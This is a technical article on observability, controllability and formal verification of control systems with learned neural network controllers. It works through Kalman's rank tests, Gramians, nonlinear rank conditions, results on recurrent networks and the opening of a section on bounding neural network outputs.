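# Observability and controllability of autonomous systems with learned controllers: what formal verification can and cannot establish

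## Observability, controllability and what a learned controller adds

Control theory is the mathematics of making a physical process behave as intended, such as keeping an aircraft at a set altitude, a reactor at a set temperature or a car in its lane. Engineers have usually derived the controller, the rule that turns measurements into commands, from equations for the process. A learned controller is produced by training and is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical weights that an optimisation procedure has adjusted using recorded data or simulated trials. The network may control the process very well without anyone being able to explain why it should keep doing so in new conditions. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that it will behave as required in every case within a stated range, including cases nobody tested.

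Before any such proof, we have to ask whether the sensors carry enough information to work out what the process is doing, and whether the available commands can take it where it has to go. In 1960, Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defined these two properties precisely as observability and controllability. Both belong to the process with its sensors and actuators. Neither definition includes the network, so it is easy to read too much into them when a network is the controller.

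### The plant and the loop

In Kalman's vocabulary, the plant is the object under control, such as a car, an aeroplane or a chemical reactor. Its inputs are the quantities that a driver or a computer can change, such as the angle of the steering wheel. Its outputs are the quantities that instruments measure directly, such as speed. Its state at a given moment is the smallest set of numbers needed to predict what the plant does afterwards, given the future inputs, regardless of how it reached that state.

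In a linear model with n state variables, one time step reads

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + e(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) the input, y(k) the output, w(k) a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and e(k) the measurement error. The matrix A determines how the state evolves from one step to the next, B where the inputs act, and C what the sensors measure.

The steps come from the way computers control things. A digital controller normally works by sample-and-hold, which Sontag (1998), in *Mathematical Control Theory*, describes for an upright pendulum: the computer reads position and velocity at fixed instants, calculates one command, and holds it constant until the next reading. Now let a network π supply the command, so that u(k) = π(y(k)). Putting this into the first equation gives the closed loop,

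x(k+1) = A x(k) + B π(C x(k) + e(k)) + w(k)

in which each output affects the next input and so every later output. A network that keeps a memory between steps adds that memory to the state. The equation covers the sampling instants only. The plant keeps moving in between, and a safety claim has to cover that motion too.

### Kalman's definitions and the two rank tests

Kalman called a state controllable if some input signal of finite duration brings the plant from that state to the zero state, and a plant completely controllable if this holds for every state. Gilbert (1963) quotes another of Kalman's definitions, in which the input can take the plant from any initial state to any desired state. The two can differ. A discrete-time plant whose A and B matrices are all zeros goes to the zero state in one step under any input and stays there, so it satisfies only the first definition. In *Lectures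 on Controllability and Observability* (1968), Kalman used "controllable" for states that can be brought to zero and "reachable" for states that can be reached from zero. The distinction disappears when A is invertible, and the any-state-to-any-state definition is the common one today.

A plant is completely observable if its outputs over a finite time, together with the known inputs, determine its state. Two different initial states must therefore eventually produce different outputs.

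For linear plants both properties reduce to arithmetic. Leave out disturbance and noise, and run the model forward n steps:

x(n) = Aⁿx(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹B u(0) + … + AB u(n−2) + B u(n−1)

The inputs can add any combination of the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B to the drift Aⁿx(0), and nothing else. So the plant is controllable exactly when the matrix

(B  AB  A²B  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B)

has rank n, meaning that its columns span all n dimensions of the state space. Waiting longer does not help. Kalman showed, for a plant with one input, that once a vector in such a sequence is a combination of the earlier ones, so are all the vectors after it.

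Subtracting the known effect of the inputs from the readings leaves the values of Cx(0), CAx(0), …, CAⁿ⁻¹x(0), which give linear equations for the unknown initial state x(0). These equations have a single solution, making the system observable, exactly when the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. Nonlinear plants need local versions of both this test and the controllability test.

Kalman's example of an uncontrollable system is a pair of identical first-order processes that share one input. The input can change the sum of the two outputs, but if it acts equally on both processes, it has no effect on the difference between the outputs, which decays at a fixed rate.

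The two tests resemble each other because controllability and observability are dual properties. Transposing A and swapping the roles of inputs and outputs turns a controllable plant into an observable one, and vice versa. Two weaker properties are often enough in practice. A plant is stabilisable if every part of the state that the inputs cannot influence decays to zero on its own, and detectable if every part that the outputs do not reveal does the same.

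Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) shows that every linear system splits into four parts, according to whether the inputs affect them and whether the outputs show them. If the system starts from rest, its response to inputs depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable. This should worry anyone who tests a machine from the outside, because an unobservable part could be growing without limit while the recorded outputs look steady, and more recordings of the same kind would not reveal it.

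### A cart on a track

Take a cart of mass 1 kg on a frictionless track, with position p in metres, velocity v in metres per second, and a motor that applies a force of u newtons, constant over each time step of D seconds. Newton's second law gives

p(k+1) = p(k) + D v(k) + (D²/2) u(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + D u(k)

so A has the rows (1, D) and (0, 1), and B is the column (D²/2, D). Multiplying them, AB is the column (3D²/2, D). The controllability matrix (B  AB) therefore has the rows (D²/2, 3D²/2) and (D, D), and its determinant is D³/2 − 3D³/2 = −D³. That is never zero for a positive time step, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable.

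The inputs themselves are easy to find. To bring the cart from position p and velocity v to rest at zero in two steps, apply

u(0) = −p/D² − 3v/(2D), then u(1) = p/D² + v/(2D)

With D = 0.1 and the cart at rest one metre from its target, the motor pushes the cart towards the target with 100 newtons for a tenth of a second. It then pushes with the same force in the opposite direction for another tenth of a second, which stops the cart exactly on the target.

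A position sensor has C = (1, 0), and CA = (1, D). The matrix with these two rows has determinant D, so the cart is observable. Its velocity can be calculated from two successive readings: v(0) = (p(1) − p(0))/D − D u(0)/2. A velocity sensor has C = (0, 1), and CA is also (0, 1), so the matrix has rank 1 and the cart is not observable. Velocity readings can be used to calculate how far the cart has moved, but not where it started. Two carts that start 100 metres apart with the same velocity and receive the same forces will always give identical readings. The uncertainty about the starting position does not fade with time, so with this sensor alone the cart is not even detectable.

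### What the rank tests leave out

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer, and a model whose entries come from measurements will almost always pass it. Sontag proves that an arbitrarily small change in the entries of A and B is enough to make an uncontrollable plant controllable. He warns that a model may therefore pass because of measurement errors even though the true plant is uncontrollable.

A system can also pass the rank test for observability when its sensor can't distinguish some states in practice. Suppose the cart's speedometer reading drifts by a millionth of a metre per second for every metre of track. Then C is (0.000001, 1), the rank rises to 2, and the cart is formally observable. But if two carts are 100 metres apart and their speeds differ just enough to make their first readings agree, then with D = 0.1 their second readings differ by 10⁻¹¹ metres per second, which is too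 little for any speedometer to resolve.

A matrix called the Gramian puts a number on the difficulty. Kalman wrote it as an integral over continuous time. Over N steps the controllability Gramian is the sum

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᴺ⁻¹B)(Aᴺ⁻¹B)ᵀ

where ᵀ marks the transpose. If W is invertible, xᵀW⁻¹x is the smallest sum of squared inputs that takes the plant from zero to the state x in N steps. Directions in which W is small are expensive to steer. For the cart over two steps, W has the rows (5D⁴/2, 2D³) and (2D³, 2D²), and moving the cart one metre from rest to rest costs 2/D⁴. At D = 0.1 that is 20,000, the two pushes of 100 newtons squared and added. Allow twenty steps, and the cost falls to about 15, with no force above 1.5 newtons. The rank is 2 in both cases.

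The observability Gramian similarly measures how strongly the sensor readings depend on each direction of the state. It adds up (CAᵏ)ᵀ(CAᵏ) over the readings, and a small value in some direction means that noise easily hides that part of the state. If each position reading can be wrong by a centimetre, the velocity calculated from two readings can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second at D = 0.1 and by 2 metres per second at D = 0.01, so sampling faster makes this two-reading estimate worse. Sontag notes that differentiating a noisy signal amplifies the noise, which is why practical state estimators integrate over many measurements.

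The time step can destroy controllability. In Sontag's example, a pendulum swings about its lowest point. If the controller holds its command for exactly one natural period, the push works against the swing for half the time and with it for the other half, so the pendulum ends each interval in the state it started in, however hard the push. Sampling at more than twice the highest natural frequency avoids the problem.

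Neither rank test accounts for a limit on the force. Kalman noted that a controllable plant can, in theory, return to zero in an arbitrarily short time. For the cart, cutting the time step from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds raises the required force from 100 newtons to 10,000. He also noted that if the input is capped and the plant runs away by itself in some direction, the controller can recover it only from a bounded range of states in that direction. The cart only coasts, so even a weak motor can bring it back from anywhere, though it may hit the end of the track first.

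The controllability test also cannot show whether a feedback law will tolerate delay. Recomputing the formula for u(0) above at every step gives a feedback law that brings the cart to rest in two steps. If each force acts one step late, the plant is still controllable when the pending force is added to the state, but the same feedback law makes the cart oscillate, and the oscillation grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every step.

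### From existence to behaviour

A system is controllable if some input can drive it to the desired state, and observable if its inputs and measured outputs contain enough information to determine its state. Neither property guarantees that a given network will find that input or use that information, so verifying a learned controller means checking whether it does.

A two-neuron network that computes u = max(0, p) − max(0, −p), which equals p, pushes the cart right when it is to the right of the target and left when it is to the left. With D = 0.1, a cart that starts at rest one metre from the target is about 67 metres away after five seconds. The network does not change A or B, so the determinant is still −D³. The two pushes that would have parked the cart still exist, but the network does not produce them.

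A controller can just as easily waste information. With the sign flipped, so that u = −gp with a positive gain g, the network at least pushes the cart towards the target. The cart is observable with this sensor because two successive readings fix the velocity, but the network uses only the current position. Its closed loop has the matrix with rows (1 − gD²/2, D) and (−gD, 1), whose determinant is 1 + gD²/2. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, the factors by which the basic motions of the loop grow or shrink in each step. Since this product exceeds 1, at least one motion grows, so no positive gain can settle the cart. Sontag finds much the same for the upright pendulum in continuous time. Feedback on the angle alone does not reliably bring the pendulum to rest at any gain, but adding a velocity term, which acts as a brake, solves the problem.

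The classical theory is connected with actual controllers. Kalman states the theorem that a linear plant is controllable if and only if feedback from the full state can give the closed loop any desired set of eigenvalues, including sets that make it stable. A designer with a correct model can calculate such a feedback matrix. But the theorem concerns what a designer could choose, and it does not determine which weights a learned controller will have after training.

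A control input computed in advance is also of little use without feedback. Sontag starts the upright pendulum at angle 1 with velocity −2, in the units of his linearised model, and applies the precomputed torque 3e^(−2t), which brings it to rest. With any error in the initial velocity, however small, the angle grows without bound under the same torque. Feedback corrects such errors, so the analysis needs to cover the closed loop with its actual controller.

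If a system fails one of these tests, that limits what any learned controller can do. Suppose two carts have only velocity sensors and are controlled by identical networks. If they start 100 metres apart with equal velocities, the networks receive identical readings and apply identical forces, so the carts stay 100 metres apart. No network, whatever its size or amount of training data, can park both carts on the same spot.

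### What there is to prove

A proof about the closed loop needs a separate specification, which fixes the starting states, the disturbances and the time span, and makes a claim about every trajectory they allow. Controllability requires only that a suitable input exists, whereas a specification applies to a given controller, and a single trajectory that violates the claim disproves it.

A safety specification requires the system to avoid certain states. For the cart, it might require that from every start with p between −1 and 1 and v between −0.5 and 0.5, under any disturbing force of up to 0.1 newtons, the cart stays within 3 metres of the target for ten seconds. A reach specification requires the system to enter certain states, for instance that the cart comes within half a metre of the target at some moment in the first five seconds. A stability specification concerns a resting state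 and has no time limit. For any chosen distance, trajectories that start close enough to the resting state must stay within that distance of it. Asymptotic stability also requires trajectories that start close enough to converge to the resting state.

Whether the cart can be said to converge to the target depends on what is assumed about disturbances. The law u = −p − 2v, with D = 0.1, brings an undisturbed cart to the target, but under a steady push of 0.1 newtons the cart comes to rest 0.1 metres away.

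A verifier is a program that takes a model of the plant, a controller and a specification and returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that it has proved the property, "falsified" that it has found a counterexample, and "unknown" that it has done neither. The network u = p is easy to falsify against the safety specification above. With no disturbance, a cart starting at rest one metre from the target passes the 3-metre mark at the eighteenth step, and anyone can replay the trajectory. Proving that a controller is safe is much harder, because the starting states form a continuum and no number of safe runs can cover them all. Many verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every state that the loop can reach. If the whole set lies within 3 metres of the target, the cart always stays within 3 metres too. If part of the set lies farther out, the approximation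 may have added states that the cart can't reach, so without a concrete counterexample the verdict is "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false property, and complete if it proves every true property when allowed enough time. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "verified" is complete by this definition, though useless. Where the two conflict, a guarantee needs soundness. An incomplete verifier fails to prove some true properties, but a "verified" result from an unsound one guarantees nothing. Even a sound verifier's results apply only to the equations and weights it receives.

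### Two looser meanings

Both words also have everyday meanings. Software engineers use "observability" for the logs, metrics and traces that let them see what a running system did. In discussions of human oversight, "controllability" often means that people can interrupt, correct or shut down a machine. Both are useful, but neither implies the corresponding property in Kalman's sense. Logging the cart's velocity a thousand times a second does not make its position observable. A stop button that cuts the motor gives the operator control in the everyday sense, but with no friction to slow it, the cart keeps rolling at the same speed.

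## Testing observability and controllability when the model is nonlinear or learned

Kalman's rank tests start from the matrices A, B and C. A fixed set of matrices can't describe a nonlinear plant, and if the model is learned, a network's weights may be all there is to examine. The claim that "the system is observable" can then refer to any of three objects.

Observability and controllability can be tested on three different objects, and a theorem that is true of one can be false of the others. The first is a plant model learned from data, which engineers test to find out whether the real sensors and actuators are enough to observe and control the physical process. The second is a recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself at every step and so has a state of its own. Kalman's definitions therefore apply to it even if it controls nothing. The third is the closed loop, where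 the network already supplies the commands, so the only inputs left are reference signals and disturbances.

### Rank conditions for nonlinear plants

Let the plant be x′ = f(x, u) with output y = g(x), where x′ is the rate of change of the state x. In *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (1977), Hermann and Krener extended both of Kalman's rank tests to such plants by replacing powers of A with derivatives.

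For observability, the derivative is taken along the plant's motion. If h is one of the outputs and the input stays constant, the Lie derivative

L_f h = f₁ ∂h/∂x₁ + … + fₙ ∂h/∂xₙ

is the rate at which the reading h changes as the plant moves. Applying the operation again gives the second derivative of the reading, and so on. A perfect record of the output over a short time contains all these values. The gradient of each one, its row of partial derivatives, shows which small changes of state would alter it. If the gradients at some state span all n dimensions, the observability rank condition holds there, and the output distinguishes that state from its close neighbours. For a linear plant the gradients are the rows C, CA, CA² and so on, which gives back Kalman's test.

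For controllability, each constant input defines a vector field, a direction of motion at every state. Follow a field h₁ for a short time s, then a field h₂, then h₁ backwards, then h₂ backwards. The plant does not quite return to its starting point. It ends up displaced by about s² times the Lie bracket

[h₁, h₂] = (∂h₂/∂x) h₁ − (∂h₁/∂x) h₂

which can be a direction that no single input provides. The controllability rank condition holds at a state if the fields, their brackets, the brackets of those brackets and so on span all n dimensions there.

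A small robot can drive along its heading θ and turn on the spot. Its state is two position coordinates and θ, so driving corresponds to the vector field (cos θ, sin θ, 0) and turning to (0, 0, 1). Their bracket is (sin θ, −cos θ, 0), which points sideways. Driving ten centimetres, turning a tenth of a radian, reversing ten centimetres and turning back moves the robot about one centimetre to the side. The three directions span the state space, so the condition holds. Kalman's test fails to detect this controllability when applied to the model linearised around a standstill, because A is zero there and B has only two columns.

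Passing these tests guarantees less than passing Kalman's. Hermann and Krener prove that, under the controllability condition, the states a plant can reach without leaving a small neighbourhood fill some volume. That volume need not surround the starting point. A car with no reverse gear on a straight road, x′ = u with u between 1 and 2, satisfies the condition everywhere but can never go back. Their example for observability is x′ = u with outputs cos x and sin x, which describes a rotating shaft with an angle sensor. Both rank conditions hold at every angle, yet two states a full turn apart always give identical readings, which matters if a cable is winding round the shaft.

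A system can also fail the observability test and still be observable. A constant state x measured through y = x³ fails at x = 0, where the gradient is zero, even though each value of y corresponds to only one x. In general, the calculation has no safe stopping point, because the theorem sets no upper limit on the number of Lie derivatives it may need (*Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries*, 2015).

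The rank conditions are harder to apply to a learned model because they depend on derivatives, while training usually penalises errors in predicted values. If the model's error at x is 0.001 sin(1000x), its values are never wrong by more than 0.001, but its slope can be wrong by 1 and its second derivative by 1,000. Each further Lie derivative uses higher derivatives of the network, which the training data constrain less and less. ReLU networks, whose neurons compute max(0, z), also have kinks where the derivatives do not exist, so the smooth theory applies only inside the regions between the kinks.

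### A circuit learned from trajectories

For an experiment on a learned plant it is convenient to have a plant whose answers are already known. Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, chose a series circuit of a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor (an RLC circuit). With their component values, the capacitor voltage V and the current i obey

V′ = 2i, i′ = −V − i + u

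where u is the supply voltage. Here B is the column (0, 1) and AB is (2, −1), so the determinant of the controllability matrix is −2. With the capacitor voltage as the only measurement, the observability determinant is 2. The true circuit passes both tests.

The learned version is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a network computes the state's rate of change and a numerical solver turns those rates into a trajectory. Islam and Bhadani trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons on 1,500 simulated trajectories with added noise. From starting points outside the training set, the squared error of its predicted voltage was on the order of 10⁻⁷.

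The paper's main tool is linearisation along a trajectory. Differentiating the network at each moment gives time-varying matrices A(t), B(t) and C(t), from which one computes controllability and observability Gramians for the whole trajectory. If both Gramians have full rank, the linearised model is controllable and observable along that trajectory. For the nonlinear network, full rank is only a local indicator, as the paper stresses. If a learned model has several resting states, its Gramians can have full rank along every trajectory tested even though no input can move the state from near one resting state to near another.

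Islam and Bhadani, however, calculated the paper's eigenvalues in a five-dimensional "lifted" space, formed by adding i², iV and V² to the two state variables. This approach comes from Koopman theory, where the aim is to find extra coordinates in which a nonlinear system behaves linearly. For controllability, the five eigenvalues range from 5.782 to 0.024 for the true circuit and from 5.815 to 0.024 for the network. For observability, they range from 2.659 to 0.002 for the circuit and from 2.703 to 0.002 for the network. All are positive, which is what the paper means by numerically full rank.

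The close agreement is evidence that the network imitates the circuit well near the tested trajectories, but it is weaker evidence about observability. The true capacitor voltage depends on the initial current and voltage, and their squares and product have no separate effect on it. An observability Gramian computed in the lifted space from the voltage alone, as the paper's formula prescribes, should therefore have rank 2, so the five positive eigenvalues must measure something else. The paper reports using finite-difference perturbations of the trajectories without identifying the lifted system's matrices, which may explain the discrepancy. The ordinary two-by-two Gramians of the learned model would have been a more direct test.

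Another problem with the controllability result is that every training trajectory used the same constant supply of 1 volt. A model in which the supply voltage u drives the current fits these data exactly as well as one in which u has no effect and a constant term drives the current instead. Unless the way the input enters was built into the model, its response to any other voltage is extrapolation, however small the prediction error.

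### What the data must contain

In control engineering, an input is called persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal a plant's behaviour. For a single input, consider a matrix whose first row is the input sequence and whose later rows are the same sequence, each shifted one step further than the row above. The input is persistently exciting of order L if the first L rows are linearly independent. A constant input fails at L = 2 because both rows are the same.

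*A Note on Persistency of Excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor, 2005) considers a controllable linear plant with n state variables whose input is varied enough to be persistently exciting of order n + L. It proves that every input-output record of length L that the plant could produce is a linear combination of segments of the one measured record. Much of data-driven control relies on this result because it lets engineers use recorded data in place of a model. But the result assumes controllability, so it cannot be used to test for it.

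Data informativity turns the question round. Van Waarde and colleagues (2020), in *Data Informativity*, ask whether every linear plant that could have produced the data is controllable. Put the measured states x(0) to x(T−1) side by side in a matrix X₋, and the states x(1) to x(T) in a matrix X₊. The answer is yes exactly when

rank(X₊ − λX₋) = n for every complex number λ

One direction follows from the identity X₊ − λX₋ = (A − λI)X₋ + BU₋, which holds for any plant that fits the data, where U₋ contains the inputs. The left side can have rank n only if (A − λI  B) does, and having rank n for every complex λ is a standard equivalent of Kalman's test.

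The condition can hold even when the data do not determine the model. For example, if the cart from the previous section, with D = 1, starts at rest at zero and receives a force of 1 newton followed by a force of 0, its states are (0, 0), (1/2, 1) and (3/2, 1). The determinant of X₊ − λX₋ is then −1 for every λ, so the condition holds. These two steps give only four equations for the six unknown entries of A and B, which leaves many models that fit the data, but all of them are controllable. The test requires strong assumptions: the plant is linear, the recordings include the whole state, and there is no noise.

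Samples of a nonlinear plant prove nothing about its behavior between them unless there is a limit on how fast it can vary. Suppose x′ = f(x) + b(x)u with one state variable, and exact measurements of b at intervals of 0.1 in x are all at least 0.05. Every point in the range is then within 0.05 of a sample. If the slope of b never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, b is at least 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 throughout the range, so the input always has an effect. If the slope could be as large as 2, b could reach zero between samples. The conclusion depends on the assumed slope limit, which finite data can contradict but never confirm. The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten samples per axis, one state variable requires ten measurements, and twelve, a common number in models of a flying drone, require a trillion.

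### An input that does nothing

Suppose the recordings are noisy and the actuator has no effect, perhaps because its cable is unplugged, so the true plant is x′ = ax. An engineer fits the model x′ = ax + bu and, because of the noise, estimates b as 0.01 ± 0.02. The model has one state variable, so its controllability matrix is the single number 0.01. This isn't zero, so the matrix has rank 1 and the model passes the controllability test.

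A controller built on that answer fails badly. Let a be 1, so the plant is unstable without control. According to the model, the feedback u = −200x gives x′ = x − 2x = −x, and the state decays to zero. In the real plant the command has no effect, so the state follows x′ = x. After five time units, the state and the command are both 148 times as large as at the start.

Sontag's warning about measurement errors applies here, so it is better to ask how much the model would have to change to become uncontrollable. Paige proposed this measure, the distance to uncontrollability, in 1981, and Eising showed in 1984 that it equals the smallest singular value of (A − λI  B), minimised over all complex λ. (The smallest singular value of a matrix is the size of the smallest change that lowers its rank.) If the distance exceeds the largest possible error in the matrices, every candidate plant is controllable,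 including the true one. In the example, the distance is 0.01 and the error may be 0.02, so the result has to be "unknown". For the cart sampled at D = 0.1, the distance is about 0.084 in units of metres, seconds and newtons. The distance depends on the units, so the error bound should use the same ones.

If "plus or minus 0.02" is a 95 per cent confidence interval, any conclusion drawn from it has only that confidence. The interval can limit how much effect the input could have, although it cannot prove that b is exactly zero. Here b is at most 0.03, so if the actuator's command cannot exceed 10, it changes x′ by at most 0.3. With a = 1, no controller can then bring the plant back once x has passed 0.3. That bound is more useful for a safety argument than a pass or a fail on the rank test.

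### Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

When the network itself is the system, its equations are known exactly and estimation error disappears. Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form

x(k+1) = σ(Ax(k) + Bu(k)), y(k) = Cx(k)

and their continuous-time counterparts. The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. The theorem has two conditions. No row of B may be zero, and no two rows may be equal or opposite, so that the input pushes every neuron differently. The function σ must also be nonlinear enough that scaled and shifted copies of it, other than trivial duplicates, are linearly independent. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) qualifies, as does the arctangent.

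Under these conditions, the network is observable exactly when it meets two requirements. First, no nonzero state vector is sent to zero by both A and C, since such a component would affect neither the current output nor the next state. Second, no group of neurons has signals that stay within the group and never reach the output. The second requirement depends only on which weights are zero, so it can be checked by tracing the network's connections.

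The nonlinearity makes observability easier to achieve. For example, suppose a network has two neurons, with A equal to the identity, B = (1, 2) and output x₁ + x₂. The linear plant with these matrices is unobservable because x₁ − x₂ never affects the output. With σ = tanh, the network is observable. The states (1, −1) and (0, 0) both give an output of 0 at first, but after an input of 0.5 the outputs are 0.905 and 1.224. The input moves each neuron to a different part of the tanh curve, and because the curve bends, the new output depends on the neurons' individual starting values as well as their sum.

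The theorem fails without the condition on σ. For σ(z) = z², Albertini and Sontag construct a two-neuron network with output x₂ − 4x₁. If the second neuron starts at four times the first, it stays at four times the first whatever the input. The output is then always zero, so no experiment can distinguish these states. ReLU, which many of today's learned controllers use, doesn't satisfy the condition either, because max(0, 2z) is twice max(0, z), so the theorem does not cover it.

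*Complete Controllability of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1997) gives the matching result for controllability. The network x′ = σ(Ax + Bu) with σ = tanh is controllable for every matrix A if B satisfies the same condition on its rows. *Further results on controllability of recurrent neural networks* (Sontag and Qiao, 1999) extends this to networks in which the input is added outside the activation function.

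Such a network can still be very awkward to steer. Use A equal to the identity and B = (1, 2) again, and let the state be (10, −10). To bring the two neurons closer together, x₁′ must be smaller than x₂′, which requires u to be greater than 20. At such inputs both neurons are saturated, and the gap closes by at most about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ per unit of time. A large negative input can first drive both values down together to about (−25, −45), where an input of 22 closes the gap at a rate of 0.23, and both values can then be raised again. The theorem is satisfied, but reaching a nearby state this way means moving both values more than thirty units down and back. The theorem also allows inputs of any size, so a cap on u can make this detour impossible. Work on steering networks with simpler signals continues. Tamekue, Chen and Ching (2024), in *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant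 inputs*, study networks that model large-scale brain activity, with electrical brain stimulation in mind.

Sun, Ching and Akutsu (2026), in *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks*, ask how many of the n nodes in a ReLU or threshold network an observer must read to recover the initial state when there is no input. In threshold networks, whose nodes are either 0 or 1, the answer can be anything from one to n. Their smallest example in which one node is enough has four nodes. In most steps, the pattern of zeros and ones moves one place along, so the observed node displays the bits one after another, and five readings identify all sixteen initial states.

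If the states of a ReLU network with n nodes can be any real numbers, an observer must read at least half the nodes to determine the initial state. If it reads fewer, more than n/2 values are unobserved. These can be moved far along a line in either direction while the observed values stay fixed. Each neuron whose input depends on the unobserved values is on at one end of the line and off at the other, so at one of the ends at most n/2 such neurons are on. Those neurons give at most n/2 equations for more than n/2 unknowns, so two initial states with the same observed values can lead to the same next state. The bound is tight, because Sun and colleagues also build networks in which reading half the nodes is enough. If all weights, biases and states are nonnegative, no neuron ever switches off, and Kalman's rank test applies unchanged.

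The proof is more convincing than the accompanying simulation. The simulation classified an observation set as insufficient if a search found two distinct initial states whose outputs stayed within 0.01 of each other over 40 steps. By continuity, any ReLU network has distinct states close enough together to meet this criterion, and the description mentions no minimum separation. The theorem also covers initial states with negative values, which a running network never visits because ReLU nodes cannot be negative after the first step.

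One can also treat the weights as the unknown state and training as the task of estimating them. *Local Observability of a Class of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) applies the rank condition to two-layer ReLU networks in this way and finds that the weights are in general not locally observable. This is because doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving those out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. This does not hinder a safety proof, because the verifier is given the weights.

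### The loop, and questions no algorithm can settle

The requirement to observe half the nodes does not apply to a plant controlled by a ReLU network, because the plant's own dynamics carry information forward whether the neurons are on or off. If the controller has no memory and computes its command from the measured output, anyone with the weights and the output record can recompute every command and subtract its effect. Hermann and Krener note that for a linear plant, if one input distinguishes two initial states, then every input does. So this kind of feedback does not change a linear plant's observability.

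When the plant is nonlinear, whether its state can be determined from its outputs can depend on the inputs the controller chooses. Let a car's speed obey v′ = −cu, where u is the braking pressure and c the unknown grip of the road. We can determine c from speed readings once the car brakes, but not while u is zero. The plant is observable in Hermann and Krener's sense, because some input distinguishes the states. But a controller that never brakes on a clear road will not produce that input, so the grip remains unknown until the car has to brake. For controllers with memory, Albertini and Dai Pra's *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for observability of a recurrent network joined to a linear system, and an algorithm that finds all pairs of indistinguishable states.

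No comparable test exists for the controllability of switching systems in general. A linear plant with a ReLU controller is piecewise linear, allowing for constant terms, because its state space divides into regions according to which neurons are on, and each region has its own linear rule. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1999), in *Complexity of Stability and Controllability of Elementary Hybrid Systems*, prove that basic questions about the stability and controllability of simple nonlinear systems are either undecidable or NP-hard. Undecidable means that no algorithm answers every case correctly. NP-hard means that no algorithm can be fast on every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. One very simple class they treat has a plane dividing the state space in two, with a different linear system on each side.

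Their theorem does not automatically cover every ReLU loop, because two linear systems generally give different next states on the boundary between them, whereas a ReLU network is continuous. The problem is still hard for continuous networks. Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, showed that a finite recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if each neuron clips its input z to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute this function as max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1). If such a network controls the trivial plant x(k+1) = u(k), the closed loop can therefore simulate any Turing machine. No algorithm can decide for every such loop whether it ever enters a given region, because that algorithm could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

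The construction needs unlimited time and numerical precision because it stores the machine's memory in the digits of the state. Over a fixed number of steps, each neuron is either on or off at each step, so there are finitely many patterns. Everything is linear within a pattern, and a solver can in principle check every pattern. Sun and colleagues point out that, for a given ReLU network on a bounded set of states, standard mixed-integer methods, which search over these patterns, can decide whether two initial states are indistinguishable over a finite horizon. The obstacle is the number of patterns, which can reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a controller with 100 neurons running for ten steps.

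## Bounding the outputs of a neural network

The number of on-off patterns grows with every step a controller runs, so most tools start with a single step and leave out the plant. They check whether every input in a given set produces an output in a permitted set, which is known as the open-loop question. For a steering network, the inputs might be all sensor readings close to a recorded one, and the permitted outputs might be all commands that turn left. For an image classifier, the usual question is local robustness, which means that the label stays the same when every pixel may change by some small amount.

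A two-neuron network is enough to compare the methods. Let h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = h₁ + h₂, with x between −1 and 1. The network computes the absolute value of x, so y ranges from 0 to 1. If the specification requires y to be at most 1.5, a verifier looks for an x in this range with y > 1.5, or for a proof that none exists.

### Exact encodings

A ReLU neuron passes its input through when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver decides whether a formula that combines arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not" has a solution. Here the formula describes the two neurons and adds the condition y > 1.5. If only the first neuron is on, y = x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, y = −x, which is also at most 1. If both are on or both are off, x and y are zero. No case allows y > 1.5, so the property holds.

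A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z and output h, add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − b), h ≤ Mb

With b = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with b = 0 they force h = 0. M must be at least the largest absolute value z can take. If M is set to 0.5 in the example, the constraints rule out every x above 0.5 or below -0.5, and the solver returns a false proof that y never exceeds 0.5. So even an exact method needs reliable bounds on every neuron before it starts.

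General-purpose solvers used to fail on networks of any practical size. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple problems about two 300-neuron networks, with a four-hour limit. Two of the SMT solvers solved none, the other two solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. The paper's own solver, also called Reluplex, solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. It extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear constraints, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. These variables may temporarily violate the ReLU function, and the solver repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately only after repairing that neuron five times.

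### Intervals and lines

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron forward through the network, without splitting the problem into cases. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. The lower bound of the sum uses the opposite bounds. Because ReLU never decreases as its input increases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the range of its output.

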